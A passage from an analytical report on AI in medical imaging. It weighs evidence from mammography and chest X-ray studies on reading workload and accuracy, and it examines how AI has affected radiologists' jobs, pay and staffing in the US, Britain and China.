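These results depend heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists read the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function, so the two groups of women were not comparable. Before adjustment, radiologists found only about 8% more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, and they recalled more of these women, not fewer. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in simulations and got similar results with several alternatives. Still, PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, and its research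 team included staff from Vara.

PRAIM measured reading time only in the AI viewer. The median was 16 seconds for a mammogram tagged as normal, 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for one in the safety net. This doesn't show that the tags saved time, because a mammogram that the software confidently tags as normal is probably quick to read anyway.

### When radiologists make poor use of AI

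In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists found more cancers with AI's help. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found no such benefit in an experiment with chest X-rays. They hired 227 radiologists through remote-reading companies and had them assess X-rays of past patients. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI system's estimate of the probability of each finding, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers compared the answers with the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

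The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, and it slowed them down by 4%. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI system didn't have, reduced their errors by 4%.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions. They became more accurate when the AI rated a finding as very unlikely and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects canceled out.

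Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray. If a radiologist and the software both flag an X-ray because of the same faint shadow, the software's result adds little evidence, but the radiologists treated it as confirmation from a separate test.

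The experiment may understate what AI assistance can do. The software dates from 2019, and the radiologists had seen only 50 examples of its output before they started. They also had to combine two probabilities, which is harder than taking a second look at a marked spot. PRAIM's safety net avoided some of this difficulty by showing an alert only after the radiologist had made a judgment.

### Giving cases to the machine alone

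If radiologists don't combine AI's predictions well with their own judgment, dividing the cases between radiologists and AI can be better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and AI costs nothing. If missing an opacity costs less than $100, AI should decide almost every case. If it costs much more, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction, and AI should decide the rest. That would reduce errors and save almost half of radiologists' time, compared with having them decide every case.

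A hospital couldn't save that much on whole X-rays, because the calculation covers only one finding and a radiologist might still have to look for the others. The experiment used eight broad categories of findings. If AI could safely decide 49% of the cases in each category, and the categories were independent, it could decide all eight for only 0.3% of patients. The categories aren't independent, because a healthy patient is likely to be clear of all eight, so the real share would be higher but still well below 49%. Screening for a single disease avoids this problem.

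*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested a similar division of work outside medicine, in judging whether statements were true. The best arrangement let AI decide when it was confident and gave people the rest. Showing those people the AI's prediction barely improved the results. The paper estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the best arrangement would still give people some statements but would be barely more accurate than AI alone. If AI capabilities plateau, human judgment could therefore keep some of its value, although fact-checking is only a loose parallel to radiology.

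In breast screening, the obvious candidates for reading by AI alone are the lowest-risk mammograms. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 30,464 of those in the AI group had risk scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists found only six cancers among them, about one per 5,000 readings, and 238 in the rest of the group. If no one had read those mammograms, radiologists would have done about 81% fewer readings than with double reading, rather than 44% fewer, and the program would have missed up to six of the 244 cancers.

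Eisemann and colleagues made a similar calculation for PRAIM. If radiologists had not read any of the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal, they would have done 56.7% fewer readings. They would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers detected in the AI group, but the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. They would also have recalled 15% fewer women.

Reading time would fall by less than the number of readings. The average reading took 39 seconds for a mammogram tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the others. At those speeds, leaving those tagged as normal unread would save about 43% of reading time. The remaining work would also be more demanding without the easy cases.

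These calculations may underestimate the number of cancers missed. A radiologist who sees a "normal" tag may look less carefully and overlook a cancer they would have caught without the tag. A trial that leaves low-risk mammograms unread and follows the women for several years would provide better evidence.

### Where AI may read without a radiologist

AI still has limited authorization to read medical images alone. Agarwal and colleagues note that the tools the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for clinical decisions typically assist a clinician instead of acting alone. In the German screening program, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that guidelines should define when AI could replace double reading, after an assessment of the risks and legal implications. Lång and colleagues say the legal position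 of AI as a standalone reader is uncertain.

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, software that reports on a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it finds no abnormalities. Certification allows Oxipit to sell the software, but a hospital still has to decide whether to rely on it and who is responsible for mistakes.

*Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022) studied the use of AI to clear normal X-rays in primary care in Oulu, Finland. Many primary care patients have normal X-rays, so this could save radiologists a lot of reports. The researchers proposed that radiologists report on an X-ray that AI judges normal only if the patient's doctor asks. Finland took about 700,000 chest X-rays in 2018. If AI had cleared a quarter of them, radiologists would have had 175,000 fewer to report. But chest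 X-rays are quicker to read than CT scans, so this would have saved fewer hours than cutting the same number of CT reports.

### AI in a working hospital

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is the largest study of AI in everyday US radiology practice. It covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at a large academic health system. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the reading queue and displayed an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

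The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours while the number of scans rose by 16%. For patients with a clot, whom a reordered queue is supposed to help, the average rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have spent longer reviewing the flagged scans. They also cite an earlier study of lung clot software at another hospital, which found no improvement in reporting times nine months after the software was introduced.

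The number of these scans each radiologist read nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while patients' death rates stayed roughly the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues see this as a sign that AI improved the workflow. But if the total number of scans grew by only 16%, about 40% fewer radiologists must have been reading them in a typical month. The hospital may simply have given the work to a smaller group. Ten scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's job, so the increase is weak evidence about overall productivity. The study describes what happened after the rollout but doesn't yet estimate AI's effect.

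Radiologists changed how they used the tool, rejecting 30% of its clot detections in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned when the software was reliable or started to trust it too much. Even after several years, some rejected half of its detections and others almost none. When it found no clot, they agreed 97% of the time.

### Reading time and false alarms

A meta-analysis cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that AI assistance reduced reading time by 27%, but in the chest X-ray experiment it made radiologists 4% slower. The effect probably depends on whether the tool shortens a long search or gives the radiologist something extra to check after a short one.

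Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, said in a July 2026 Imaging Technology News article that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down by making them work out which detections are false. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who describes himself as an AI optimist, told Issue Number One, a City University of New York student publication, "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI." In a 2024 American College of Radiology survey cited in the same article, 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% said the tools' accuracy met expectations.

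PRAIM allows a rough estimate of how much reading time alerts add. Radiologists saw the safety net's alert on 2,233 mammograms, and accepting it led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. If each alert added 69 seconds (the difference between median reading times of 99 and 30 seconds), the alerts took about 43 hours, or 13 minutes per cancer found. That seems well worth the time. The total was low because the alerts appeared on fewer than 1% of mammograms. A hospital that runs a dozen tools, each with a higher false alarm rate, could lose much more time.

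Prashant Warier, who founded the radiology AI company Qure.ai, told Issue Number One that its value was "more about early diagnosis than reducing workload."

Software that drafts reports is more directly meant to save time. It can turn a radiologist's dictated findings into the summary at the end of the report, but it doesn't find anything in the images. Rad AI, which sells such software, says it saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, or 11%. Its co-founder Jeff Chang estimates that reporting used to take 75–80% of a radiologist's day, according to Imaging Technology News. Both figures come from a company with an interest in showing large savings. Langlotz also thinks starting from a draft saves quite a bit of time. Drafting could help in US hospitals as much as in European ones, because it doesn't depend on having a second reader. The radiologist still has to check the draft, and could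 easily overlook a fluent sentence that names the wrong side of the body.

### Using the same tool at another hospital

An AI tool can lose accuracy at a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in its training data. Even if its error rates stay the same, a larger share of its alarms will be false where the disease is rarer. In pooled studies, AI tools detected 88% of lung clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. At those rates, about 61% of alarms would be real at a hospital where 20% of the scans show a clot. Where only 5% do, about 25% would be real, and radiologists would spend most of their follow-up time on false alarms.

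The share of scans in each risk group can shift too. Transpara's developers set its scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score. In MASAI, only about 7% got a 10, which slightly increased the saving because fewer mammograms needed two readers. If 20% had scored 10, the number of ordinary readings would have fallen by 40% instead of 46%. Such shifts therefore don't change the saving much, but a change in the number of cancers with low scores would matter more.

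In PRAIM, Vara's software sorted mammograms in about the expected proportions. The company had set its thresholds on older German mammograms to tag 60% as normal and include 1.5% in the safety net. Across PRAIM's 12 sites and five makes of mammography machine, the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%. These shares don't show whether the software was equally accurate at every site. All the sites were also in one country's screening program, and Vara monitored the software and updated the AI models three times during the study.

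Lång and colleagues expect differences between AI systems or between mammography machines to matter less than differences between radiologists. That is plausible while a radiologist reads every mammogram. If AI clears scans alone, no radiologist would notice if it started missing cancers after a change of scanner. A random audit of 10,000 low-risk mammograms would contain only about two cancers, so the hospital would learn more by adding old mammograms with known cancers, as with rare factory defects.

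### From readings to working hours

Suppose a radiology department spends 20% of its working hours on breast screening, with three quarters of that time going to reading and the rest to follow-up tests and meetings. If AI reduces the reading time by 44%, the department's total hours fall by 6.6%. Departments that read no screening mammograms, or that already use single reading, save no time this way.

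Radiologists may spend the saved hours on other patients. Jessie Gommers, lead author of the latest MASAI paper, told AJMC, a US health care journal, that AI could ease the pressure on radiologists and free them for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times.

European screening programs can get most of this saving with existing AI. The version of Transpara that reduced readings by 44% was already in use in 2021. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that in principle this only requires connecting the software to existing IT systems. Slower AI progress would hardly affect these programs, but slow adoption could delay the saving for years. Removing the one remaining human reader for low-risk mammograms depends mainly on long-term safety evidence and legal permission.

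## Medical imaging: jobs and pay of radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, AI is about as good as radiologists at some tasks, such as finding cancer in screening mammograms. But the United States has more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton now says he was talking only about image analysis.

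### The US record since 2016

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. Official figures are too imprecise to confirm this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 31,960 jobs in May 2023 and 28,700 in its 2025 figures, but the margin of error puts the 2023 figure alone anywhere from about 28,700 to 35,200. The wage survey behind the 2023 estimate also leaves out partners in many practices. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* gives a higher count of 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023.

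*AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 Works in Progress article by the researcher Deena Mousa, puts radiologists' average income in 2025 at $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by roughly 35% in those ten years, so the real gain was about 10%. The Medscape survey gives $571,000 for 2025, up 9% in a year. That implies about $524,000 the year before, so the $520,000 figure may be a year older.

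Hospitals have also kept adding training posts in diagnostic radiology. The totals below come from figures in AuntMinnie (2026):

| Year | Posts offered | Posts unfilled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 19 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 25 |

RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026) lists 1,241 posts for 2026, apparently including two joint posts with nuclear medicine. The number of applicants has fallen 15.5% since 2023, according to APDR, the association of radiology program directors. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of AI may discourage medical students. Programs still fill 98% of their posts, so any such discouragement has had little effect on the supply of radiologists so far.

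If the country had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, the last new ones would have finished around 2021, because training takes five or six years. At roughly 1,000 training posts a year, it would now have about 5,000 fewer radiologists, equal to 13% of the number enrolled in Medicare.

Employers are still looking for more radiologists. The recruiting platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Some postings may advertise the same job, so the total is probably more reliable as a sign of strong demand than as a count of vacancies.

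The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of radiologists to grow 3% to 29,600 by 2035, about as fast as US employment overall. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies radiology, projects 25.7% more radiologists in 2055 than in 2023 if the number of training posts stays at its 2024 level, and 40.3% more if it rises. Many radiologists doubt that anyone can forecast their workforce 30 years ahead, according to *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* in Radiology Business.

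### Shortages in Britain and in the scanning room

The United Kingdom also has too few radiologists, although three quarters of its radiology departments use AI. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every department replied, puts the shortfall at 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants (fully qualified specialists). The consultant workforce grew by 4.3% in the latest year, but the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 9% in England. Only one department in five says that AI has reduced its workload.

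The shortfall is the number of extra radiologists the College thinks safe care requires, and the College campaigns for more posts. Hospitals can't necessarily afford to hire them. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, double the share a year earlier. Meanwhile, the National Health Service (NHS) spent £362 million on outside reading services, extra paid sessions and temporary radiologists, enough, the College says, to pay the salaries of more than 3,000 consultants.

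Imaging technologists, who position patients and operate the scanners, are also scarce in some places. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labor market that size. Employers there made about one hire for every four job postings. O'Donnell and Jones run training programs for such jobs, so they have an interest in reporting a shortage, but their figures come from the data company Lightcast.

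The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects technologists' jobs to grow 5% by 2035, with 15,300 openings a year. Their median pay is $80,110, less than a fifth of a radiologist's. A shortage of technologists limits what AI can do for patients, because faster reading doesn't let a hospital scan more people if nobody is free to run the scanner.

### Whether the tools fall short in practice

Mousa gives three reasons why AI hasn't replaced radiologists: the tools do worse in hospitals than on tests, regulators and insurers require a doctor, and reading scans is only part of the job.

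Much of her evidence about performance comes from older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In a study of about 430,000 mammograms from 43 US clinics between 1998 and 2002, doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who used such software found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same mammograms without it found 68%. Many of those using the software seemed to take the absence of a mark to mean that the breast was healthy.

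Newer tools can also make mistakes. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Of the models in 2024 that reported how many sites they were tested at, 38% had been tested on data from a single hospital. One radiologist told her about a tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

This explanation is out of date for mammography, where a modern tool helped radiologists in the MASAI trial find more cancers with far fewer readings. The explanation is more convincing for the rest of radiology, because tools for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the models on the market, but these conditions account for only a minority of scans. Mousa also says that every question requires its own model. That is less true in 2026, because a general-purpose model can generate comments on any scan, though a hospital would still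 have to check whether they were reliable.

Even an accurate tool may not save time. More than half of UK radiology departments use AI to help interpret images, and nearly three quarters of those say it has not changed their workload. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), Andrew Moriarity, the Michigan radiologist, compares health care AI to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. According to RSNA, a society of radiologists, the researchers Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue that current evidence favors neither full automation nor having doctors and AI work together on every scan. This fits the chest X-ray experiment, in which splitting the cases between doctors and AI looked better than having them work together on each one.

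### Whether the rules protect the jobs

The FDA requires more proof for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show that the tool performs as well as those already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool also has to prove that the tool will reject scans it can't handle, such as blurry ones. IDx-DR, which checks photos of the retina for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few tools to meet this requirement. It can be used only on adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the disease, and it has to refer patients to a specialist if the photos are poor.

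Insurers are another obstacle. Mousa quotes malpractice policies that cover a reading only if a licensed physician has reviewed it, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion." Insurers fear that one software fault could harm many patients at once. The maker of IDx-DR got around this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics follow the FDA's conditions.

These rules explain why US hospitals don't let AI sign reports, but not why hospitals still need so many radiologists to sign them. If a tool let each radiologist sign twice as many reports, a hospital could follow every rule with half as many radiologists. So the rules can prevent full automation, but they would protect far fewer jobs if assistive tools saved a lot of time.

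### How much of the job is reading

Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A commenter on her article pointed out that the study counted meals and personal time as part of the working day. Much of the remaining time went on teaching and interventional procedures, which not every radiologist does. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that UK consultants spend 48% of their time reporting on scans. Jeff Chang estimates 75–80% for US radiologists, but his company sells reporting software.

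Many US radiologists' jobs are becoming narrower. The share who do no interventional work rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). Some do little except read studies. Chang used to read 150 to 200 in a night shift.

Radiologists' other tasks limit the job losses AI could cause but don't rule them out. If AI halved reading time, it would save 18% of radiologists' working hours by the 2012 estimate and 24% by the UK one. Herpfer argues that doctors would spend the saved time on their other tasks. That is likely in hospitals where those tasks are piling up, but a hospital short of money could hire fewer radiologists.

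Britain has 68 consultant radiologists for every 100 the College says it needs. Halving reporting time would reduce the need by 24%, to 76, which still leaves a shortfall of about 11%. If reporting work then grew by 5.9% a year, the recent growth rate for complex scans, the time spent on reporting would return to its old level in about 12 years.

### Why the number of scans keeps growing

Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures from the Journal of the American College of Radiology that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. People often attribute this to the aging population. If that is the main cause, the growth will continue whatever AI does. AI could also create work for radiologists if cheaper or faster reading leads doctors to order more scans.

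Aging seems to explain little of the rise in caseloads. *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* (2025) estimates that if people of each age kept getting scans at the current rate, Americans would have 17–27% more scans in 2055 than in 2023, depending on the type of scan. Aging accounts for only 12–27% of that increase, and population growth for the rest. Together they would add at most about 0.7% a year, while the 25% rise in caseloads works out at about 3% a year. Even if the population has aged faster in recent years than it will on average until 2055, that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

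Most of the recent growth therefore probably comes from more scans per person. In England, the number of CT scans ordered in emergency departments doubled between 2016–17 and 2023–24, while visits per person stayed about the same. The Royal College of Radiologists blames the increase on new guidelines that call for more scans, doctors' reluctance to take risks, and the use of scans in place of a physical examination or a senior colleague's opinion. The American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin reports that US emergency departments order 5.3% more imaging per visit where non-physicians help treat patients.

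These causes have little to do with cheaper image reading. In Britain, image reading was a bottleneck, and the NHS keeps missing its targets for reporting times.

The evidence that easier reading increases demand comes mostly from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa cites a Vancouver hospital where radiologists' productivity rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. For patients discharged from emergency departments, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 after the switch to digital. Imaging per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch, according to Mousa. She concludes that demand is elastic, because doctors ordered more scans once they got results sooner.

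This is plausible, but scanners also became faster and better in those years, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from quicker reading. That growth may also have slowed. According to Applied Radiology's *Since 2010, Imaging's Share of Aggregate Healthcare Spending Has Declined*, greater use accounted for only about a fifth of a 35.9% rise in imaging spending, or roughly 7 percentage points.

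The effect may be weaker with AI. Insured patients pay only part of the price of a scan, and a fixed fee doesn't fall when reading gets cheaper, so AI would have to increase demand mainly by shortening the wait. At the hospital that used AI to detect lung clots, the number of scans rose although results came no faster, so shorter waits can't explain the increase. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing hospitals that adopted AI at different times and checking whether doctors ordered more scans after reading got faster.

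### Which tools the payment rules favor

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to cover software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 2001 and paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. At 50 readings an hour, that came to $350 an hour, before the cost of the software. By 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of US mammograms, although large studies had found little or no benefit. Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018.

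Current rules favor tools that speed up a radiologist over tools that replace one. Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurer for people with low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI clear a normal scan alone would save a few minutes of a radiologist's time but lose the payment. With software that drafts reports, its radiologists can sign more of them, and the hospital can bill for each one.

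The payment rules also affect radiologists' earnings. US breast radiologists' pay increasingly depends on how much work they do. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist, suggests in Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) that this could change their pay substantially if AI starts to read images alone.

At the reading speeds in the German PRAIM study, a radiologist who read every mammogram could do about 70 an hour. If AI took over all the ones it tagged as normal, the radiologist would read only about 54 an hour, because the remaining ones are harder. If the fee per mammogram stayed the same, income per hour of reading would fall by 24%, unless insurers paid more for difficult cases.

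In *Who will get rich out of radiology AI?*, Ward reports that the radiologist Christoph Agten and his colleague Heathcote Ruthven argue that most of the gains from AI will go to employers, vendors and private-equity firms. That seems likely where radiologists earn a fixed salary. Those who own their practice are in a better position because they keep the income from any additional reports they sign.

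### How iKang cut its radiologists from 400 to 160

The clearest case of AI reducing the number of radiologists is iKang, a Chinese company that provides health check-ups, mostly paid for by employers. It has more than 150 centers in 54 cities and reads 7–8 million medical images a year, mainly X-rays and CT scans. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how iKang reorganized the work.

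Each center used to have two or three radiologists, who divided the scans and worked separately. A general physician then combined their findings with the patient's other results in a final report. Accuracy varied because radiologists in smaller cities saw fewer difficult cases and had less experienced colleagues. Pay depended mostly on seniority. The company was reluctant to pay bonuses for finding suspicious spots because it pays for the first specialist visit after each alarm, and bonuses could encourage false alarms.

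iKang began testing AI in 2021 and introduced it at all its centers in 2025. The software, from an outside vendor, reads each scan first and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist then checks the marks, looks through the rest of the scan and makes the decision. The company estimates that this halved reading time. It moved most of the reading to 16 regional centers, so a scan from Yinchuan can now go to specialists in Xi'an. Some branches kept a radiologist to comply with local rules.

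| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists | About 400 | 160 |
| Images per radiologist per year | About 20,000 | About 50,000 |
| Where they read | Mostly alone, at each branch | Mostly in 16 regional centers |
| Pay | Based mainly on seniority | Higher salary, bonuses for extra reading, penalties for errors |

The images per radiologist assume 8 million images a year in both periods.

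The company decided which radiologists to keep based on ability, error rate, reliability, work attitude and seniority, and those who stayed tended to be more experienced. They got higher pay, experienced colleagues to consult and more time for difficult cases. Gong and colleagues report higher job satisfaction but don't say how much pay rose or what happened to the 240 radiologists whose jobs disappeared. Total labor costs fell. Even if the remaining radiologists had received a 50% raise, the payroll would have been 40% smaller.

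Patients seem to have benefited too. iKang reports fewer missed diagnoses and a smaller gap in quality between cities. Complaints fell by about half, though there were few to begin with.

AI probably doesn't account for the entire staff reduction. If it halved the time per scan and nothing else changed, iKang would have needed about 200 radiologists. The other 40 or so jobs must have gone for other reasons, such as the pooling of work in regional centers. Pooling might have eliminated the need for many jobs even without AI, because radiologists at quiet branches may have had idle hours. At 250 working days a year, the workload per radiologist rose from about 80 images a day to 200, the top of the range that Chang read in a US night shift. iKang's figures all come from the company, and there was no comparison group that centralized without AI.

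The iKang case still weakens part of Mousa's explanation. Jobs were lost even though a radiologist reads every scan, so the company didn't need permission for AI to work alone. iKang lacked the other conditions she describes. Its radiologists did little besides reading, and the number of images stayed about the same, so the time saved led to job losses. By contrast, the Mayo Clinic in the US, which treats very sick patients and uses its radiologists for much more than reading, increased its radiology staff by 55% over a decade.

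### The dispute over replacing readers

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's 11 public hospitals, said on a panel, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. He suggested that AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones, which he said could bring "major savings." Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists* reports that two other hospital chiefs on the panel supported using AI this way. One of them, Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, called the idea "a game-changer."

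The financial argument for cutting radiologists is that a hospital that buys AI and keeps them all has to pay for both. This argument is strongest for a health system with a fixed income, which can't earn more by reading more scans. A hospital paid per scan can profit from AI without cutting staff, as long as it has more scans to read. The NHS could also save money without dismissing anyone if AI reduced its spending on outside reading services.

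Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, thinks the possible savings are small even for a health system with a fixed income. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS: Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*, he says radiologists' labor accounts for less than 1% of his system's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all the radiologists would therefore save less than $92 million a year, while the system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. AI wouldn't eliminate that deficit, but a much smaller saving could still be worthwhile if patients were safe.

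Opinions differ on whether AI-only reading is safe. David Lubarsky, the other hospital chief, said that when his system's AI finds nothing in a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately lead to harm and deaths. The Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it was "deeply disappointed" and wanted technology to strengthen physicians' judgment instead of replacing it.

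Lubarsky's figure is plausible for mammograms. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer in only about 2 in 10,000 of the women with the lowest risk scores, so Suhail's warning seems exaggerated for this group, although both figures may leave out undetected cancers. But Katz spoke of replacing "a great deal" of radiologists, who also read CT scans, MRIs and other images. There is much less evidence that AI can safely read those alone.

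### Whether radiology is a guide to other jobs

Many people now cite radiology as proof that fears of AI job losses are exaggerated. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says pessimists confuse the task of reading scans with the whole job. Herpfer makes a similar argument about accountants, who moved to advising clients when spreadsheets automated their calculations.

But radiologists have unusual protection. Patients can't choose a cheaper AI reading, because the law generally requires a doctor and public insurers won't pay without one. A hospital that replaced its radiologists would risk expensive lawsuits. Few people can enter the profession, so a fall in demand might lower pay or reduce vacancies long before it reduced the number of radiologists. Pay is therefore a better measure of demand than headcount, and it doesn't yet show a fall.

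Mousa replies that many skilled jobs resemble radiology because they combine varied tasks, serious consequences and demand that grows when the work gets cheaper. In such jobs, she expects software to create more human work at first. She contrasts them with content moderation, where machines make 94% of decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Her argument seems reasonable for lawyers or engineers, but it gives people with narrower jobs little reason to expect the same. Herpfer's example has the same weakness, because the number of accounting clerks fell while accountants moved into advisory work.

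The past decade is also an imperfect guide to the next. For most of it, hospitals used tools that could each detect only one or a few findings, and iKang finished introducing its system only in 2025. Herpfer limits his reassurance to the medium term and to cases where AI can't do every part of a job.

Data entry clerks have more in common with iKang's branch radiologists than with doctors at the Mayo Clinic. They spend most of the day on one task, the amount of work doesn't grow much when it gets cheaper, and their employer can send the documents to another office online. Their work also doesn't require a license. Factory inspectors are somewhere in between, since many also help find the cause of defects, and someone has to be at the factory to handle the parts.
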